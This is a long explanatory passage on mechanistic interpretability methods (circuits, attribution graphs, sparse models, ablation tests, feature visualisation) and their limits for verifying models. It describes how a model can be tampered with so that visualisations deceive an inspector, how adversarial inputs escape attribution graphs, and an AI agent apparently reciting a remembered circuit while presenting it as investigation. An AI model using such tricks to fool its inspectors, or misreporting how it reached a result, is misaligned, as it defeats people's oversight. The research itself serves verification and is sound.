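To explain how the parts of a network work together, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The whole exclusive-or network is a circuit, since its two neurons and their weights compute a function people can name. In a larger network, researchers first have to find which parts matter for the behaviour they want to explain. They then propose what each part contributes, and change some parts to check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

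### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with a network trained on one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112. The sums wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

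The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows why this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

Inside the network, an angle takes the form of its cosine and sine, two waves that rise and fall as the number increases. Two identities from school trigonometry combine angles A and B in this form:

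cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first gives 0·(−0.866) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1)·(−0.866) + 0·0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. A third identity makes this step easy:

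cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C

Since cos C and sin C are constants for each answer, the output weights only have to multiply two existing numbers by constants and add the results.

With 113 possible answers, a single wave barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers always score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. All five peak together only at the right answer. If they had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

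Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. If it is right, the weights from the neurons to the output should contain little except a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and these ten components do reproduce the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the neurons with the formulas the account implies raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy. The other 79 neurons fitted such formulas less well, so the explanation is only nearly complete.

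The work also revealed gradual learning that tests of behaviour had missed. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it kept failing on other pairs until about 8,000 passes later, when it rather suddenly began to get them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The five waves had been growing steadily before the jump, so somebody who knew what to measure could have seen the new ability forming. But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already decoded the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

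Nobody needs a circuit to verify this network, since a computer can run all 12,769 possible pairs. The network matters because ordinary training produced a clean algorithm that nobody had designed. The algorithm also isn't limited to one architecture, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, both networks had a single task with a known mathematical structure, and language models have neither advantage.

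### Twenty-six attention heads for one name

GPT-2 small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could do this task, called indirect object identification, by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the model does something similar, using a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

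Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of its first appearance. A second class uses this information to make later heads, called name movers, take less information from "John". The name movers then take most of their information from "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two other heads make "Mary" less likely. The researchers speculate that this hedging limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

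The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above and on another with three unrelated names. In the first run, they then replaced the signal from one head to a chosen later part of the model with the same signal from the second run. If the score for "Mary" fell a lot, that connection mattered.

To test the whole circuit, they removed everything outside it by mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs. In the exclusive-or network, the average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25. Setting h2 to 0.25 removes all its information about which input the network received, but leaves the average output at 0.5. Setting it to zero would raise the average output to 1, because the rest of the network depends on h2's usual level. Researchers who use mean ablation instead of zeroing are therefore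 less likely to confuse the effect of losing information with the effect of a general disturbance.

A circuit is faithful in this test if it performs about as well alone as the whole model does. In GPT-2 small, the raw score (logit) for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. With the 26 heads alone, the gap was 3.10, or 87% as large.

That number is encouraging, but a second experiment shows how much it can leave out. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the right name to the output took over. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads and suggest that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

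This compensation, known as self-repair, makes ablation results harder to interpret. Removing a part may have little effect because the model does not use it, or because another part takes over its role. Self-repair also makes it easy for an incomplete explanation to score well on faithfulness. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within about 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit that included them.

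Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked that the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, but failed when they searched for the set that would make the two differ most. Removing that set produced a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. So the circuit was a fair summary of how the model normally worked, but a poor guide to what the model could still do after someone changed it. Developers who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would need to know what the changed model could still do.

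The circuit did predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the right name by detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also did not explain the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are removed.

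### Attribution graphs

Working out a circuit by hand for each behaviour is slow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method from Anthropic that draws a partial circuit for almost any prompt, using a substitute for the model whose parts are easier to label.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, rather than rebuilding the layer's activations, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature in the cross-layer version reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP neurons gives the replacement model. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

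The method also works with neurons, which would have been a simpler choice. In 2025, the features did much better than neurons on the researchers' measures of interpretability and reconstruction. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons give equally sparse explanations, which is a reason to repeat the comparison.

The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, after the researchers had left out the easiest. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they calculate what the features got wrong and add it back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and freeze them. The corrected version then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this isn't evidence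 that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee the match.

Freezing the attention patterns and some factors that rescale the activations makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If a feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow.

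Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes nodes that have little influence on the output. It usually cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Other researchers can build such graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* for models that already have transcoders.

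*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the best-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. The graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the word "Austin". Features for the word "capital" also contribute, through a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so both explanations are partly right.

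The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model continue with words that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". If the rest of the computation had not depended on "Texas", the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

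Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those. A quarter is impressive for a commercial model, but an inspector who had to explain whatever a model does would fail about three-quarters of the time.

The method holds activations fixed in the layers where the researchers intervene, so some of the changes they see inside the model will necessarily agree with the graph. Changes in the final answer are much better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also made a more general comparison by disturbing the corrected replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over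 many layers the differences built up, and the sizes of the effects could diverge badly. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which features matter than for predicting what a given change will do.

Attempts to trace arithmetic have also had mixed results. To add 36 and 59, the model computes the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others, then combines the results to get 95. This differs from the single algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network, although some of the features do repeat at regular intervals. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled several arithmetic features when they relied on ordinary text examples,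 and found the errors only because they could check every two-digit sum. They had no equivalent way to check their labels for other features, such as the many for refusing requests.

Some gaps in the method bear directly on safety. Attackers deliberately use unusual inputs, and these tend to produce mostly error terms, which nobody can interpret. In a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, but a failure may come from a feature that should have been active. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognises a name, and it may make up an answer when this happens by mistake. To see that in a graph, researchers have to guess which inactive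 features to include from tens of millions.

The third gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. That step was in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs four months later to explain attention patterns through pairs of features. Researchers at OpenAI think this extension rarely yields simple circuits, because the computation is still spread over many attention heads.

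### Models trained to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to be easier to trace. They started from the idea that ordinary networks are hard to read because everything connects to everything else. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

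The models learn to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Their pruning method learns an on-off switch for every node, which is a single neuron or a channel for reading, writing or attention. Training turns off as many nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task low. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation over the whole training text.

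In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one. These steps explain the choice down to the model's individual weights, whereas Claude's Texas features belong to a substitute network.

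The researchers used a second circuit to predict when the model would fail. To decide whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary, dense models of similar ability made the same error. Deriving the failure from the circuit before looking for it is better evidence of understanding than a good ablation score.

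On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same pruning method found in dense models with similar overall loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were also necessary. But the researchers read only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those three because they looked simple. Some nodes had a clear meaning only within the task. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the diagram omits other neurons and channels that have 1,217 more connections.

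Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a sparse model larger improves the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers hope only to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

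They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond at every layer, using small networks called bridges to translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task. The dense model had only four layers, so nobody yet knows whether bridges would work for a frontier model. The researchers suggest training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. That would take less computation, but researchers would have to decide in advance which inputs are relevant.

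### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to get simple parts out of an ordinary model without retraining it. Where an SAE divides up a network's activations, parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. It replaces each weight matrix W, which turns a list of input activations x into a list of outputs, with a sum of simple parts:

W·x ≈ (v1·x)·u1 + (v2·x)·u2 + (v3·x)·u3 + …

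Each part measures how strongly the input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. Many different sums of such parts give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the leading version, by Bushnaq and colleagues, in which training also produces a function that scores each part's importance for each token between 0 and 1. Training favours sums in which most scores are zero, and removing a part with a score of zero should not change the computation.

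The largest result so far comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these are in use, and the model needs only 205 of those, or about 2%, to process an average token. If each of those parts has a clear role, people with good tools could explain one step of the model's computation by explaining about 200 parts.

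This approach is attractive for verification because a full account of the weights, unlike an attribution graph, would cover inputs that nobody has tried. In practice the account still depends on data, because a part counts as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A part that is essential on one token in ten million, and unused otherwise, would fall below that threshold.

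Size is a more immediate problem. *Weights Read and Write Features* argues that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues works only on four-layer toy models, and that the parts it finds in larger models are hard to interpret and poor targets for editing. The paper proposes a rival method that ties the parts to features in the activations and is meant to scale, so there was an incentive to stress the earlier method's failures. But the 67-million-parameter result also came from a four-layer model, and frontier models are enormously larger.

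### How strict a test can an explanation pass?

Much of the progress since 2022 depends on what researchers accept as a faithful explanation. Even the choice of average in mean ablation matters. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with the same grammar but different names. An ablated head therefore lost the particular name but could still signal that a name came next, and the circuit did not have to explain that signal. Gao and colleagues averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes more information, so the remaining circuit has to account for more.

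Mean ablation tests only which parts of a network matter, not whether people have interpreted those parts correctly. Suppose someone claims that h1 in the exclusive-or network detects whether at least one input is 1, when it actually counts the inputs that are 1. Both accounts get the same score because they include the same neuron.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, can distinguish the correct account of h1 from the mistaken one. It replaces the activation of one part of the model with the activation that part has on another input, chosen because the explanation implies that the two inputs are equivalent for that part. If the explanation is right, the output should stay about as good as before. The mistaken account implies that (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent for h1. But h1 is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, and swapping in the 2 changes the output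 on (1, 0) from 1 to 2. On the correct account, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equivalent, and swapping their values of h1 doesn't change the output.

In a large model, researchers would make such swaps throughout the network at once, so every vague label and missing part would further reduce the model's performance. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for their circuits, but write that full confidence in them will require some form of causal scrubbing. Even passing that test would not prove a circuit correct, because the swaps use only a sample of inputs.

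Another demanding test replaces a model's real activations with those that a written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still works. The network that adds numbers came close to passing when formulas replaced 433 of its 512 neurons. No language model has come close. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This doesn't discourage him, because such strict tests at least let the field tell when it is making progress. The 87% for the circuit in GPT-2 small and the near-perfect performance for 12 nodes in a sparse model were both measured with weaker metrics.

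## What do visualisation tools show, and when do they mislead?

Researchers have to think of an explanation before they can test it strictly, and that usually takes several rounds of looking at a part of the network, guessing its role, changing something and looking again. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an AI agent work out the roles of attention heads and MLP layers in six known circuits. The agent averaged about 14 calls to its analysis tools per part. At that rate, analysing the 26 heads of the GPT-2 small circuit would take about 370 calls. That would be nine working weeks if each call required an hour of programming, but only about an hour if each call took ten seconds.

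A useful tool lets people see a network's state, search it and change it quickly. Older tools mostly only let people see it. This can mislead them, because people who can't test an explanation by changing the network may accept the first one that fits.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to visualise a neuron is to run a large set of images or texts through the network and keep the few that activate the neuron most. These examples are real inputs, but they can share features that have no effect on the neuron. If all the top photographs show a dog on grass, nobody can tell from them whether the neuron responds to the dog, the grass or both together.

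Feature visualisation avoids this by building an image from scratch. It works like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed, and the procedure adjusts the pixels of an image, starting from random noise, to raise the neuron's activation. If a(x) is the activation on image x, the procedure looks for the image that maximises

a(x) − λ·R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets its weight. The same procedure works for a whole channel (one detector applied at every position in the image), a layer or an output class.

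Without the penalty, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns that the network responds to strongly but that rarely occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that popularised the method, describes three kinds of remedy. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step, which also removes genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The third uses a separate model of what real images look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the other model. Researchers have kept the adjustments that made pictures easier to understand, so a readable picture is only weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning people can understand.

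A single optimised image can also show too little of what a neuron detects. One neuron's image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the procedure had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the neuron mainly detected fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The article applied the same technique to the cat-and-car neuron and took the mixture as a sign that neurons might be the wrong unit to study. Cammarata now rejects that interpretation.

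### How much people learn from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured whether optimised images help people predict what a network does. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

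The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, and the task may favour photographs, since people can match one photograph to another by general resemblance. But the researchers chose photographs for the questions because people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. Optimised images may still be useful, but a much simpler method worked better in these experiments.

The researchers also made the task as easy as they could, by choosing one new photograph that activated the channel about as strongly as any in the dataset and another that activated it about as weakly as any. In a later and much larger experiment, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine vision models. With photographs as references, people scored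 about 80% on the easy version for all nine models. For two of the models, the researchers then made the task harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with optimised images.

Images at the 99th percentile still activate a unit more than nearly all others, so this is a small change. The researchers also checked that the activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of extreme values that might have had a different meaning. People had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most without learning much about its ordinary behaviour. This is a serious limitation for verification, because the behaviour that matters may not involve extreme activations.

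The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and from about 1 million to 400 million training images. Units didn't become easier to interpret as models or training sets grew, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1, the oldest. This is evidence against Cammarata's expectation that larger models learn neurons with narrower, more recognisable meanings. It isn't conclusive, because even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and crowd workers with a page of pictures can't investigate a neuron the way he does, with AI tools and as much time as he likes. But his judgements of what counts as one meaning haven't been comparably tested with outside participants. Such tests are rare partly because of their cost. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000.

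### Pictures that can be faked

People can misread an honest picture, but a picture can also have nothing to do with what the network normally does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that makes this happen. Suppose F is a unit that detects feathers and D one that detects doughnuts. The researchers add a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation, which is easy to recognise because it starts as noise. They then combine the three into a new unit:

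A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F + k·E − k)

Suppose k is 100, D is 3 and F is 5. On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 5, and A behaves exactly like the feather detector. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the first term is 3 and the second is 0. The procedure therefore maximises D and draws a doughnut.

By putting such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1, the researchers could make its units' visualisations show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy. Both methods require someone to tamper with the model, and the researchers don't know whether anyone would. But an outside inspector is there partly in case the developer is hiding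 something, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such an inspector can't rely on feature visualisation.

They also found a related problem in a network that nobody had tampered with. They took the output units of InceptionV1, whose meanings are known, and fed each unit's optimised image back into the network. If an optimised "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from optimised images were no more similar to those from photographs of the same class than activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because an optimised image needn't have realistic colours or textures. A difference in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts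 of objects, suggests that the optimised image activates the "cat" unit through different units than photographs do.

Better optimisation can't fully solve this. Geirhos and colleagues prove that people who know only a unit's highest and lowest activations, and which inputs produce them, aren't guaranteed to predict its activation on a new input any better than by guessing the midpoint. They can't even reliably tell whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if they know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that raising an input never lowers the activation.

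In the exclusive-or network, for example, with inputs between 0 and 1, both hidden neurons peak at (1, 1) and reach their lowest value at (0, 0). Their pictures therefore differ only in the height of the peak. But on the input (1, 0), h1 is at half its maximum and h2 is at zero.

The theorem describes the worst case, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did beat chance, so images that produce extreme activations can be useful even though they guarantee nothing. The theorem is also no argument against looking at inputs from the whole range of a unit's activations, which takes little effort and is probably the best habit for anyone interpreting neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

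### Maps of layers and of single images

Inspecting units one at a time gives no overview of a layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried to provide one in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They recorded a layer's activations on many images and arranged them on a flat map, with similar activations close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualisation to draw each average. The atlas of InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) has regions for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears and watery backgrounds. Each cell is labelled with the class it most supports, and cells that average more activations are larger.

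An activation atlas is a good way to notice unexpected links that a network makes. However, it has all the weaknesses of feature visualisation and some of its own. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two must distort some distances between activations, and an averaged activation may be one that no single image produces. Rare activations get small cells or disappear into the average of their neighbours, so an atlas is a poor way to look for rare faults.

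A saliency map shows only which parts of one particular input influenced the output. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a class. In the exclusive-or network, the gradient at (1, 1) is −1 for both inputs. So lowering either input should raise the output, and setting one to 0 does raise it from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, setting both to 0 should raise the output to 2, but it stays at 0. The map is correct for small changes around one input but can be badly wrong for larger ones.

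Other versions try to produce cleaner maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through each ReLU, and its maps have crisp outlines that look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps like these depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they used networks trained on shuffled labels. Such networks can memorise their training images but cannot learn any real connection between image and label.

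Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, and their maps were misleading in a subtler way. The pattern of positive and negative influence lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the outline came from the photograph.

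This became the standard warning against judging explanations by eye, but the original result may partly reflect the choice of images. On a photograph with one prominent object, almost any map will highlight that object, whatever the network does. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

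Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image model and finds that randomising the weights changes the maps a great deal. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That goes too far, because a map could depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions. As Geirhos and colleagues point out about their own check, passing doesn't establish that a method is trustworthy, though failing is evidence against it.

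### Browsing a language model

Current tools for language models let users inspect a model's internals and intervene on them in the same place. Researchers built the *circuit-tracer* library partly because the tools for finding, viewing and testing circuits were scattered across several other libraries. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and attribution graphs, offers a version of *circuit-tracer* that needs no programming.

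To study the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a user enters it and chooses a model such as Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The site draws a pruned graph of the features that contributed to the answer. Selecting a feature shows passages of text with the tokens that activated it most strongly highlighted, along with a list of the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The user then picks the features that seem to matter and groups similar ones into "supernodes", perhaps one for Texas and one for capitals. The result is a small diagram of how the model might have reached its answer.

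Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes how users can go beyond viewing a diagram and test it by steering features or whole supernodes from the same page. If the model still answers "Austin" after the user turns down the Texas group, either the diagram is wrong or another path has taken over. If the answer changes to a different capital, the result supports the diagram. Such tests used to require writing code, so the main gain is that an ordinary user can now try and reject many explanations in an afternoon.

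Searching is less dependable. Neuronpedia lets people search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the text of their explanations or by running a passage through a model to see which activate. Searching explanations for "deception" finds those with similar wording, usually written by a language model. If nothing relevant comes up, the model may have no such feature, or the feature's explanation may be wrong. Running a passage through the model avoids relying on explanations but depends on choosing the right passage.

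The models people can browse are also fairly small. The *circuit-tracer* developers tested the tool on models with up to 14 billion parameters. To use it on a leading commercial model, an outside inspector would need that model's weights and transcoders.

### AI agents as users

Even with good tools, a person needs a long time to group and label the features of one graph. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that a language model can do this about as well as people, based on automatic scores of how interpretable the groups are. Its pipeline found a group for the required intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. The pipeline also annotated 200 graphs made from Wikipedia text, and a second model selected those worth a person's attention. Selecting graphs this way is sensible even though the tool is imperfect, provided nobody assumes the graphs it didn't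 select are safe.

Other systems are designed to imitate more of a researcher's work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent finds SAE features and another explains them, tests its explanations with adversarial examples, and revises them. By default it writes 24 test cases and aims for 80% accuracy, so an explanation can reach the target while giving wrong predictions on four of them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent investigates both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. A description of only one of these can leave out the important part, as with the neuron that adds "John".

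Haklay and colleagues' experiment is the most informative about how well such agents do, because human experts had already published explanations of all six circuits. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed several hypotheses about each part, wrote new prompts to test them, examined attention patterns, and swapped activations between prompts. A second model judged whether its conclusions matched the experts'. The agent did fairly well, but designing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage over a simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed batch of results and answered once.

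Agreement with experts turned out to be a questionable measure anyway. Published work had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them, so the agent's conclusion about that head seems better supported than the published one.

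A bigger worry was that Claude might be remembering the circuit rather than working it out from the experiments. When asked directly, it could list the heads of the GPT-2 small circuit and their roles without running anything, though it had not mentioned this while "investigating" them. The researchers tested how far it relied on the evidence by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its performance dropped substantially once more than about 70% of each result was noise, so it was not simply reciting. Below that level its performance barely fell, either because the real pattern was still recoverable or because Claude filled the gaps from memory.

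Agents built on late-2026 models would probably do better than one built on Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025. They have also read more of the literature, which makes old circuits an even worse test. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a new paper in which GPT-6 Astra interprets and edits a model's raw weights, given to it as text rather than pictures. Willison found that a model running on his laptop could handle one of the examples. This resembles what a person does with the exclusive-or network. An AI system could do it for far more numbers than a person could, but that doesn't mean it could do it for billions of weights.

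Another way to judge an agent's hypotheses is to test whether they help anyone make predictions. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave language-model judges hypotheses about how a model had changed during training, and measured whether the judges became better at telling earlier behaviour from later. The hypotheses helped significantly in 21% of cases when written by a model that had summarised the transcripts, 45% when based on single SAE features, and 90% when based on groups of related features. The SAE features revealed patterns that reading the transcripts had missed. However, a hypothesis can improve predictions without correctly describing the mechanism.

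### From looking to intervening

A picture of a strongly activating input proves only that this input activates the unit. That can refute a label, as the spoon refuted "dog heads", but it can't confirm one, because the picture doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs or whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

Feature visualisations also add little to people's understanding of what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation, which anyone with the network could measure directly. They were right 60% of the time with no visualisation and 68% with optimised images, and simpler pictures helped about as much.

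Interventions can test explanations that people can't reliably judge by eye. Haklay and colleagues reasoned that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score groupings of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts'. The experts did better than chance, but the heads within their groups were still far from interchangeable.

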